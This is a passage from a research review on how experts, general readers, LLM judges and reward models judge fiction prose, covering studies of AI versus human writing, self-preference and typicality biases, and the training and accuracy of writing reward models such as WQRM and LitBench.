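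The table also shows how much members of each group agreed with each other. After fine-tuning, two experts picked the same passage as better written about 84% of the time, and two general readers did so about 60% of the time. Both figures are rough conversions from kappa. The experts' agreement can't come mainly from a shared preference for human text, as it could in *Art or Artifice?*, because their choices were split 58% to 42%. It is therefore better evidence than the agreement in that paper that trained writers share standards for judging prose.

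Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the experts' preference changed because fine-tuning removes the stylistic habits of prompted AI text. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI text and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, experts were also less likely to choose passages with high Pangram scores, but this adds little evidence. Pangram flagged nearly all the AI passages in that condition and none of the human ones, so avoiding high scores was almost the same as preferring human text. In a further analysis, measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the link unexplained.

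All three AI models in the experiment date from 2024, and experts might like newer models' prose better. The evidence on this is only anecdotal so far. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who had just begun reading the winning stories called them "not especially good", although ChatGPT had rated them very highly.

### The reasons each group gives

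The judges also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often preferred a passage because it flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. These readers described its emotional effect with words such as "moving" or "powerful" but seldom said what in the text produced it. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and quoted specific lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives, imagery and sentence structure, and criticised repetition and overwriting.

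Sometimes the two groups noticed the same feature and valued it differently. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is famous for long sentences. In another pair of passages, an expert praised the one full of internet slang for its distinctive voice, while a general reader found it hard to follow and chose the plainer one.

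Experts often gave the same reasons for their judgements. Two criticised the same passage in an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two others named the same image of a blue flowerpot as the strength of a passage in the style of Cheryl Strayed. But trained writers can also judge writing by how easy it is to read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after the experiment and told them which AI passages they had preferred. One writer worried that they had looked mainly for readability and might have passed over something more unusual.

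### Ordinary readers and whole stories

Short imitations of famous authors are unusual reading, and other studies have tested general readers on complete stories. In the main experiment of *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, each participant read one short story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. The preprint reports 1,498 participants in this experiment. According to the news report *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*, the version in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* has 1,682 participants and uses three stories by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes.

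Readers gave ChatGPT's stories higher ratings on both measures. They also gave higher ratings when they believed a person was the author, regardless of who wrote the story. The highest ratings went to AI stories that the researchers had presented as human, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Another 905 adults read both kinds of story and guessed the origin of each, but did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. The "new research" that Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) described in December 2026 was this same study.

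The large number of participants makes the finding look more general than it is. With 1,682 readers in two equal groups, a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that readers liked the AI stories much more. The study also compared only three stories of each kind. If one of the human stories happened to be dull or difficult, it would lower the average rating for human stories no matter how many readers took part.

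An informal test with a different audience had a similar result. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked visitors to rate them and guess whether a person or an AI had written each one. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, visitors couldn't reliably tell and preferred the AI stories to those by award-winning authors. Visitors to a fantasy author's blog probably read a lot of fantasy, so a lack of interest in fiction is unlikely to explain their choices.

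Book sales suggest the opposite. *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, by Holloway, describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI writing sold less than human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, advertising and an author's existing readers, so they don't measure the appeal of the prose alone. But buyers have to want a whole book, while participants in the experiments only had to like a page or a short story.

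Buyers may also avoid books they suspect are AI-written. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers enjoyed a piece of writing less when they believed AI was involved, even when the text was identical, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the effect. People who rate texts for a reward model should therefore not know who or what wrote them, because otherwise their labels will partly reflect authorship, which cannot be reliably determined from the text.

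### What users ask for

The WildChat logs show what kinds of stories people ask for, rather than which of two texts they choose in an experiment. Gupta and colleagues found that users often wanted familiar forms such as romance, time travel, vampires and happy endings. About 49% of the fiction conversations were fan fiction, which borrows existing characters or settings, and 27% contained sexually explicit material.

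Many users also asked repeatedly for nearly the same story. In more than 30 conversations, one user asked for stories about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, who travels back in time to prevent her parents' marriage. The prompts were long and specific, and the user changed a few details each time. Among the most active 2% of users, 69% of prompts were repetitive in this way, according to Automaton. Gupta and colleagues call the most persistent of these users "infinite story demanders" and compare them with audiobook listeners who replay the same books, including one who listened to Stieg Larsson's trilogy for more than five hours a day.

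Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess a story against what the user asked for. Researchers often penalise AI fiction for predictable plots and familiar phrases, but in a genre such as erotica, readers may want some predictability. Gupta and colleagues also object to testing models with short, generic prompts, because many real users describe the story they want in detail.

The logs are weaker evidence about what most readers prefer. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in the whole dataset fell from 34% to 7.1%. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 on a free website that required no account, so the users may not resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Repeated requests are also hard to interpret. A user may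 ask again because the last version was enjoyable, or because it still wasn't right. Gupta and colleagues think enjoyment explains many cases, but the logs contain no ratings that could confirm this.

Someone who asks for a familiar plot, such as another vampire romance with a happy ending, may still care about the prose and prefer the version with sharper dialogue. Such requests are better evidence against penalising generic plots than against using experts to judge how well a writer executes a plot.

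### Better judgement or a different taste?

One view is that experts detect qualities that other readers miss. In support of this view, experts agree with each other and can point to the lines that support their choices. They may also notice faults that become tiresome only after many stories. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* complained that phrases such as "inky darkness" recurred across AI stories. Each reader in the main Villanova experiment saw only one story, so could not notice such repetition. A scalar reward model has the same limitation because it scores each story separately.

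The general readers' weak agreement could mean they read less carefully. They were paid participants from an online platform, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on such platforms used language models to complete their tasks. Random or careless answers would lower agreement and bring a group's choices closer to a 50/50 split.

The opposing view is that expert taste is one taste among several. People who have learned the same standards will agree with each other whether or not those standards make writing better for anyone else. The 28 writers in the imitation experiment were all between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, and nearly all had studied in the same kind of programme. They had also written the human passages, so they were judging work by people with the same training. The standards taught in such programmes also change over time. Chakrabarty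 and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of how American writing courses moved from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the following decades.

Carelessness can't fully explain the general readers' choices either. They chose the fine-tuned passages 70% of the time, which random answers would not produce, and it is reasonable to want the clear, easy prose they said they preferred. Varied tastes within the group could also explain the low agreement. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would help to distinguish carelessness from varied tastes, because careless readers would change their answers more often than readers with firm but unusual tastes.

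The evidence supports part of each view. Trained writers seem to share standards that can be learned, and the best evidence is the kappa of 0.67 after fine-tuning. But these studies don't show that other readers would be happier with the experts' choices, even after reading more. The studies with expert judges share a lead author, Tuhin Chakrabarty, and drew mostly on American writing programmes. Experts from other literary traditions, or editors of romance and fantasy, might share different standards.

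Expert labels are more consistent, which is useful for training a reward model, but they are expensive. In *Art or Artifice?*, one expert's assessment of a story took about half an hour and cost $20. Votes from ordinary readers, such as those on Reddit, are far cheaper. But if those readers resemble the general readers in the imitation experiment, a reward model that learned their average preference would tend to favour prompted AI prose over human passages that most experts considered better.

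## Do reward models favour generic, polished prose, and why?

LLM judges often favour generic, polished prose over writing that professional writers prefer, but trained reward models do so less consistently. In one test, the reward model Skywork-8B-v0.2 chose published authors' paragraphs over AI imitations 90.3% of the time, while GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, did so 7.5% of the time. Proposed causes include training data that mostly reward error-free writing, a bias towards longer text, and raters' preference for typical text. Each has some support, but little of it comes from experiments on fiction.

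### What professional writers correct in AI prose

A good way to define generic prose is by what professional writers change in it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) asked eight writers with training in creative writing to edit 25 AI paragraphs each and describe every problem in their own words. The writers came up with about 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories, keeping only those that at least four writers had raised. They then had 18 writers use the categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

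| Fault | What the writers objected to | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | Misused words, unclear pronouns, hedges such as "seemed to" | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 20% |
| Needless exposition | Repetition, or stating what readers could infer | 18% |
| Cliché | Phrases and ideas that overuse has made stale | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate wording that interrupts the story | Part of the other 17% |
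| Lack of detail | General statements where a scene needs specifics | Part of the other 17% |
| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between past and present | Part of the other 17% |

The writers made 8,035 edits, about one for every 27 words, although the prompts included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to focus on subtext. The three models had the same faults in similar proportions. They also used the same stock phrases, such as "hung in the air", and the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the paragraphs.

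Here, "generic, polished prose" means fluent, correct writing that relies on clichés, ornate wording, needless exposition and vague description. Missing subtext counts as needless exposition, because a narrator who explains every feeling leaves nothing for readers to infer. The definition excludes the two most common faults in AI prose from 2024, awkward wording and poor sentence structure. Those faults suggest that the prose was less polished than it looked, at least to a professional.

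Prose can become more polished without becoming less generic. The writers also rated the original quality of each paragraph. The better paragraphs needed fewer corrections than the weaker ones for awkward wording and cliché, but about as many for needless exposition and lack of detail.

These faults are partly a matter of opinion. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they marked overlapped by a little more than half. Two of them called one simile a cliché, while the third deleted it as needless exposition.

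### Do judges prefer prose with these faults?

The most direct evidence comes from LAMP-test, the part of the Writing Quality Benchmark in which professional writers ranked an AI-written paragraph against two revisions of it, one by AI and one by a writer. All three versions have much the same content, so they differ mainly in how many faults remain. The professionals tended to rank the writer's revision first, the AI revision second and the original last.

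Chakrabarty and colleagues tested Skywork and several LLM judges on these paragraphs. The table also gives results for Synthetic Mirror, which pairs published authors' writing with AI imitations, and Style Mimic, which pairs famous authors' writing with student imitations. In both, choosing the published author's writing counts as correct.

| Model | LAMP-test | Synthetic Mirror | Style Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
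| Skywork-8B-v0.2 (reward model) | 54.2% | 90.3% | 34.0% |
| o3 | 41.4% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 40.3% | 39.5% | 67.3% |
| o1 | 39.8% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2% | 31.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 7.5% | 47.7% |

On LAMP-test, every LLM judge tended to choose the version that the writers had ranked lower, while Skywork leaned slightly towards the writers' choices. The judges' scores of 38% to 41% are well below the 50% expected from guessing. The standard error for 603 distinct pairs is about 2 points, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because each paragraph appears in more than one pair. The judges may partly have preferred longer text, since the writers who edited the larger set of paragraphs deleted text more than twice as often as they inserted it.

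Synthetic Mirror shows a much wider split. GPT-4o chose the human paragraph in only 7.5% of comparisons. A preference for its own writing can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o wrote only half of the imitations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Even if GPT-4o rejected every human paragraph paired with its own imitation, it must also have rejected at least 85% of those paired with Claude's.

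In one example from the same paper, an LLM judge preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. Both describe a restaurant meal at which the narrator's family feels out of place. The AI version calls the meal "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", the kind of explanation the writers tended to cut. The judge praised the AI paragraph's emotional depth. A single example picked by the researchers can't show how often this happens, but it fits the LAMP-test results.

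A few examples in the prompt can change a judge's preferences. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's score on Synthetic Mirror from 7.5% to 39.5%, but raised its score on LAMP-test only from 37.8% to 40.3%. The examples seem to have made GPT-4o more likely to choose human writing without making it much better at detecting the faults that writers remove.

### Why does Skywork's preference change?

Skywork scored 90.3% on Synthetic Mirror by preferring the originals to AI imitations, but on Style Mimic, where the labels only assume that the famous author's version is better, it usually preferred the student's. The students worked from a detailed description of the original's content, so they may have stated its meaning more explicitly. In one pair, Cheryl Strayed ends a passage about a dying mother with the fragment "To stay, to stay", while the student's version describes "a commitment to her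 own dignity". A preference for explicit prose could explain the Style Mimic result, but it doesn't fit the Synthetic Mirror result, because it would have led Skywork to prefer the AI imitations.

In a third result, from StoryRMB, existing reward models did much worse on sets with a human-written story, and Xia and colleagues concluded that these models tend to prefer AI stories. The paper's text gives no separate figures for Skywork, but Skywork's overall score of 31.0% means that it chose the human story in at most 69% of those 509 sets, or about 38% if it chose at random on all the others. If it preferred human writing as strongly as on Synthetic Mirror, it would have chosen the human story in about 76% of them, using the same Bradley–Terry conversion as before.

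Both studies tested the same Skywork model, so the type of judge can't explain this difference. The source texts probably explain much of it. Synthetic Mirror uses *New Yorker* fiction, but the human stories in StoryRMB come from a Reddit writing forum. The AI stories in StoryRMB came from newer models, prompted to write prose that was "deeply human, not robotic". A reward model that prefers these AI stories may sometimes be right, since the annotators only confirmed an assumption that the human story was the best.

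Length may also have contributed. Synthetic Mirror required the AI imitations to match the length of the original paragraph. StoryRMB set a minimum length for the AI stories in the prompt, but excluded human stories only if they had fewer than 100 words. If the human stories were generally shorter, a reward model biased towards length would tend to reject them. Comparing the lengths of the human and AI stories in each set would show how much this matters.

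Human ratings help to separate justified preferences from bias. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with the AI stories significantly ahead only on authenticity and elaboration. An LLM judge, also not told who wrote the stories, strongly favoured the AI ones and clearly overrated them compared with human readers. It gave every AI story a perfect score for several qualities, including fluency, originality and creativity, so those scores couldn't help to choose the best AI story.

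WritingPreferenceBench can test whether reward models favour predictable prose when all the texts are written by AI. In English, the median chosen text was rated 3, for creative work, and the median rejected text 2, for competent but predictable work. A reward model that favoured predictable prose should therefore score the chosen text higher in fewer than half of the pairs. RM-Mistral-7B did so in 62.6% of pairs and the smaller Skywork model in 53.1%, although the chosen texts were longer, which may have helped both. These results suggest that reward models respond only weakly to the difference between creative and predictable writing, but they don't show a general preference for predictable prose.

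### Training pairs that reward freedom from errors

*Beyond Correctness* argues that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. Its evidence is that they do much worse on its writing pairs, which were filtered to remove texts with serious errors, than on RewardBench. This is a plausible inference, since much preference data concerns facts, code and safety, but the researchers did not examine the models' training data or test whether a reward model trained on different data did better.

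It also explains indifference better than it explains a preference for generic prose. A reward model that could only detect errors would have no basis for choosing between two error-free texts, so it would score about 50%. To favour the generic text, it would have to treat unusual writing as an error. This could happen, because novelists deliberately use sentence fragments, odd word choices and shifts of tense, which would usually count as mistakes in a business email. An experiment could test this by adding such features to otherwise unchanged passages and measuring how the scores change.

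Chakrabarty and colleagues also point out that both responses in an ordinary preference pair may be equally flawed. The paragraphs in their collection needed an average of about 1.3 corrections for cliché and 1.4 for needless exposition. If both responses in a pair are full of clichés, the label gives little evidence about whether clichés are bad. A reward model could be trained on thousands of such pairs without learning to penalise the faults that professional writers correct most often.

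### Length and fluency

*Writing-Zero* (2025) compares the writing of versions of one language model trained in different ways. It describes two weaknesses of reward models for creative writing. They often score longer responses higher, and they may reward responses that add an explanation or praise of the writing. A bias towards length would favour generic prose because needless exposition and ornate description both make a response longer.

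| Training | Mean response length | Mean length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Example texts only | 1,251 | 125 |
| Scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Generative reward model | 1,292 | 58 |

Responses from the version trained with the scalar reward model were about 50% longer than those from the version trained only on examples, and their redundant explanations were more than three times as long. A language model learns to write whatever its reward model scores highly, so this is fairly good evidence that the scalar model rewarded padding. It doesn't show that all scalar reward models do so, or that generative ones don't. The two versions trained with reward models also used different algorithms, which may account for some of the gap.

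The evidence for a fluency bias is weaker. ArmoRM and both Skywork models did better on the StoryRMB sets where fluency mattered most than on those where characterisation mattered most, but the two InternLM2 models did worse on the fluency sets. Recognising a fluent winner also doesn't show a bias towards fluency. To show that, researchers would need to test the models on sets in which the most fluent story was not the best one.

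Xia and colleagues measured how much sentence length varied in the stories each reward model chose, using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a story has more unusually short or long sentences. If a model favours even prose, its choices should have lower kurtosis than the labelled winners. Kurtosis was 23.6% lower for ArmoRM's choices and 15.6% lower for those of the larger Skywork model, but 0.6% to 6.4% higher for those of the other three general-purpose models tested. So only some of these models favoured even sentences. ArmoRM still chose the labelled winner on StoryRMB more often than the other four models.

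### Judges that prefer familiar text

LLM judges often rate their own writing above other writing of similar quality, which researchers call self-preference. One explanation is that they prefer text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text easier to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

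If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. A language model usually gives its own writing a low perplexity, because it tends to generate tokens that it gives a high probability.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher ratings to responses with lower perplexity, whether or not the judge had written one of them. This preference could explain why GPT-4o preferred Claude's paragraphs to those of published authors, since the two models share many stock phrases and GPT-4o would find the authors' sentences less predictable. Measuring GPT-4o's perplexity on each paragraph in Synthetic Mirror would test this.

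Familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the responses that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference should have disappeared. It still measured 1.48 on coding tasks, where 1 means none, but only 1.03 on health questions. Judges also favoured their own responses more when they correctly identified them.

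*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. The study compared answers in different languages, so the share could be quite different when a judge compares two English stories.

Trained reward models can also acquire these preferences, because language models label some of the training pairs. But Skywork's score on Synthetic Mirror shows that a reward model built on a language model does not have to share GPT-4o's preference for AI imitations.

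### Raters who prefer typical text

People may have a similar bias. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that human raters systematically favour typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to think better of text that is easy to process. If raters have this bias, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will have it too.

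Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a response is by how probable it is under a base model, meaning a language model before any training on preferences. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would write it, and α is the strength of typicality bias. The last term, ε(x), is the same for every response to the prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

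If π is the language model being trained and β sets the size of the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, reinforcement learning maximises the average, over responses written by π, of:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Moving r inside the logarithm gives an equivalent expression:

−β log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))

Apart from a constant, the average of this expression is −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible π, written π*, is therefore:

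π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next step is to substitute the formula for the reward. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β), the result is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The term ε(x) drops out because it multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt by the same amount. The exponent is 1 when there is no typicality bias (α = 0). Typicality bias raises it above 1, which makes probable responses more probable and improbable ones less so.

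Suppose the base model would write one of two equally good stories, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 69% for the first story and 31% for the second. The effect is larger when there are many good alternatives. If raters think nine stories are equally good, but one has a probability of 20% and the others have 10% each, an exponent of 2 raises the first story to 33%, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 80%.

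Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs with equal correctness scores and tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. Using two base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

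The researchers also examined four other preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because they did not match these pairs for correctness, and a correct answer may be more probable than a wrong one. The labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, also came from GPT-4, so they are not evidence of what human raters prefer.

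Even the HelpSteer result may partly reflect real quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and the clearer one may also be more typical. An analysis that matches answers on correctness would then count this difference in quality as bias. The datasets also consist largely of chat responses and summaries, where typical wording is often useful. Readers of fiction might have a weaker bias towards typical wording, or none.

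The estimates of α also can't go straight into the formula, because the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. For responses of 200 tokens, the average is the total divided by 200, so the exponent should be 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. Even this exponent can have an effect. If a response's average log probability per token is 0.1 higher than that of another response of the same length, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 1.8, though an exponent of 6.7 would imply a far larger increase.

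If the formula used the probability of the whole text, it would predict that raters prefer short responses, because every extra token makes a text less probable. That conflicts with the bias towards length that *Writing-Zero* and others report in reward models. The derivation shows how a preference for typical text could narrow a language model's writing, but the measurements don't establish how strong the effect is.

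If typicality bias is real, more accurate reward models won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' preference for conventional responses. Changing the raters might help more. In the imitation experiment, general readers chose prompted AI passages about twice as often as experts did, which suggests the two groups differ in how much they like typical prose. Estimating α separately for each group would test this.

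### Stock patterns in the training texts

Some generic prose comes from example responses rather than reward models. A language model usually learns from such examples after its initial training, and it can pick up stock plots and phrases from them. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the training data of an open model. Chakrabarty and colleagues found the same phrases in text by GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, and suggested that the developers had used overlapping examples or had trained one model on another's output.

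*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that learning from examples can leave a model's responses either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. If the examples teach a model to write about Elias and his lighthouse, the same lighthouse may appear in all 16 drafts, and even a good reward model can then do little through best-of-n selection.

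## How are reward models for writing trained, and how accurate are they?

Reward models trained on writing do much better than general-purpose ones on the benchmarks their developers use. One trained on professional writers' edits scores 74.3% on the Writing Quality Benchmark. Another, trained on Reddit votes, correctly predicts new votes 78% of the time, and a third, trained on automatically constructed pairs, picks the best of four stories 75.0% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because each uses a different definition of better writing. The first and third also partly measure how well the model tells human writing from AI writing.

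### Professional writers' edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on LAMP, their collection of AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They labeled each edited paragraph as better than its draft without having anyone compare the two, which is a reasonable assumption given how professional writers ranked the paragraphs in LAMP-test. They used a version of LAMP with 1,282 pairs, split into 1,000 for training, 67 for choosing settings and 215 for testing.

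The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer gave the drafts a median score of 7, while another gave them a median of 2. To correct for such differences, Chakrabarty and colleagues subtracted each writer's mean from their scores, divided by that writer's standard deviation, and rescaled the results to between 1 and 10. In one published example, a writer's edits raised a paragraph's score from 3.3 to 7.0.

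A model can be trained on these data in three ways. In the pairwise form, the model reads both paragraphs and names the better one. Each pair appears in both orders, so 1,000 pairs give 2,000 training examples. In the scalar form, the model reads one paragraph and predicts its score, which also gives 2,000 examples. In the combined form, a single model trains on all 4,000 examples.

The most accurate versions use ModernBERT-Large, an encoder, which is a language model that turns text into numbers but doesn't write text. It condenses each paragraph into a list of numbers, v, and in the scalar form converts that list into a score between 1 and 10:

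score = 1 + 9σ(w · v + b)

Here σ is again the logistic function, and training adjusts w, b and the rest of the model to minimise the squared difference between the predicted score and the score the writer gave. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a fixed scale, so a paragraph's 7 can be interpreted without comparing it to other paragraphs' scores.

In the pairwise form, the model computes the cosine similarity of the two paragraphs' lists of numbers, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't show on its own which paragraph is better. The method can work because the model processes both paragraphs together, so each list can also reflect the other paragraph and which one came first.

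The others are fine-tuned versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which write their answers as text. The best of these was also trained on explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 70.2% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, four points below the best ModernBERT version. Chakrabarty and colleagues were surprised that the smaller model did better, and suggest the reason may be that they trained Llama by adjusting only a small number of added weights.

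### How much of WQRM's score is AI detection?

Every LAMP training pair contains unedited AI text and AI text that a person has revised, with the revised text labelled as better. A model can fit these pairs by learning what good prose looks like or by learning to recognise traces of human writing. On Synthetic Mirror, where the human-written paragraph is always the correct choice, WQRM scored 99.8% and the AI-text detector Pangram scored 100%.

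The table shows how the plain averages change without Synthetic Mirror, together with the results on two of the remaining datasets.

| Model | All five datasets | Without Synthetic Mirror | LAMP-test | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM, ModernBERT, combined | 74.3% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 51.0% |
| WQRM, ModernBERT, scalar | 73.4% | 66.8% | 76.1% | 51.0% |
| WQRM, ModernBERT, pairwise | 67.7% | 59.8% | 71.2% | 46.8% |
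| WQRM, best Llama version | 70.2% | 62.8% | 74.9% | 52.8% |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 65.0% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| o3 (LLM judge) | 64.3% | 63.5% | 41.4% | 59.6% |
| Skywork-8B-v0.2 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 55.8% |

Leaving out Synthetic Mirror increases WQRM's lead over Pangram from about 9 points to 12, so detecting AI text can't explain all of WQRM's score. But it also reduces WQRM's lead over o3, which was not trained on LAMP, from 10 points to 4.

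Detecting AI text probably also helps WQRM on Art or Artifice, where it scored 80.6%. Each of the dataset's 12 prompts has one *New Yorker* story and three AI stories, which make three mixed pairs and three AI-only pairs. (The paper describes a quarter of the pairs as mixed, but these counts give half.) A detector that got every mixed pair right and chose at random on the rest would score about 75%, close to Pangram's 72.6%. WQRM's score corresponds to 58 of the 72 distinct pairs. If it got all 36 mixed pairs right, it got only 22 of the 36 AI-only pairs right, or 61%, which random choice could easily produce.

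LAMP-test provides the best evidence that WQRM learned something about prose. Every version of each paragraph in the test began as AI text, and WQRM agreed with the writers' rankings on 72.6% of pairs, while Pangram did only slightly better than chance. However, the writers who ranked these paragraphs came from the same group whose edits had trained the model, so the result provides little evidence about other professionals. A preference for shorter text may also have helped WQRM, so it would be useful to compare its accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the shorter paragraph.

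On Style Mimic, where humans wrote both paragraphs, WQRM matched the assumed labels 67.3% of the time and Pangram 47.3%. This is further evidence that WQRM does more than detect AI text, though several LLM judges did equally well without special training. On LM Arena, which records the votes of ordinary users, WQRM did no better than guessing. Training on professional edits therefore gave it no measurable ability to predict these users' preferences. Skywork, which was trained on general preferences, did slightly better.

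Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the writers' edits to the LAMP-test drafts one at a time. WQRM's median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although WQRM was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. The scores therefore respond to small changes, but the reason is unclear because every edit both corrects a fault and adds human wording. Scoring human edits that make a paragraph worse would help identify the reason. If the score still rose, WQRM would be responding to the human wording.

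Evidence from outside the benchmark is mixed. In a separate study, nine professional writers agreed with WQRM on 66% of comparisons. But *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that WQRM's scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with annotators' judgements of whether a news text was "slop", meaning low-quality AI writing.

Some of the training labels for a second version of WQRM rest on assumptions about authors. Because LAMP contains no purely human writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students and graduates of writing programmes, all labelled 7.5. The retrained model gave 50 passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and gave language models medians between 4.8 and 6.6 when their prompts had little detail. The researchers concluded that current language models are far behind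 trained writers. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence about the size of the gap, because the training labels had already put published human writing near the top of the scale and some of the test passages were by the same five authors.

### Readers' votes

LitBench, by Fein and colleagues, avoids the problem of AI detection because people wrote both stories in each pair. The stories come from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 or later, so no story appears in both.

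A higher vote count doesn't always mean that readers liked a story more. The researchers therefore applied several filters to both sets.

| Filter | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum votes | Each story has at least 10 upvotes | Very small counts are mostly noise |
| Story length | At least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens | Shorter posts are hardly stories |
| Vote margin | The winner leads by at least 25% of its own votes | Near-ties reveal little |
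| Timestamp | The winner appeared later than the loser | Earlier stories have longer to collect votes |
| Length balance | Winners are longer about as often as they are shorter | Before this step, 65% of winners were longer |

The timestamp filter does the most to separate quality from exposure. It keeps a pair only if the newer story has more votes, so the winner's lead can't come from having been visible for longer. This discards many pairs in which the older story really was better, but the forum has more than a million stories, so enough pairs remained.

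To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on less carefully filtered data. With 395,000 pairs that ignored timestamps, accuracy on the LitBench test set levelled off at about 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that respected timestamps but not length, it levelled off at about 70%, and the model usually chose the longer story. More data did not make up for worse labels, but the comparison favours the full set of filters because the test set was filtered the same way. A model that learned to prefer longer stories would lose accuracy on a test set with balanced lengths, even if Reddit readers do tend to prefer longer stories.

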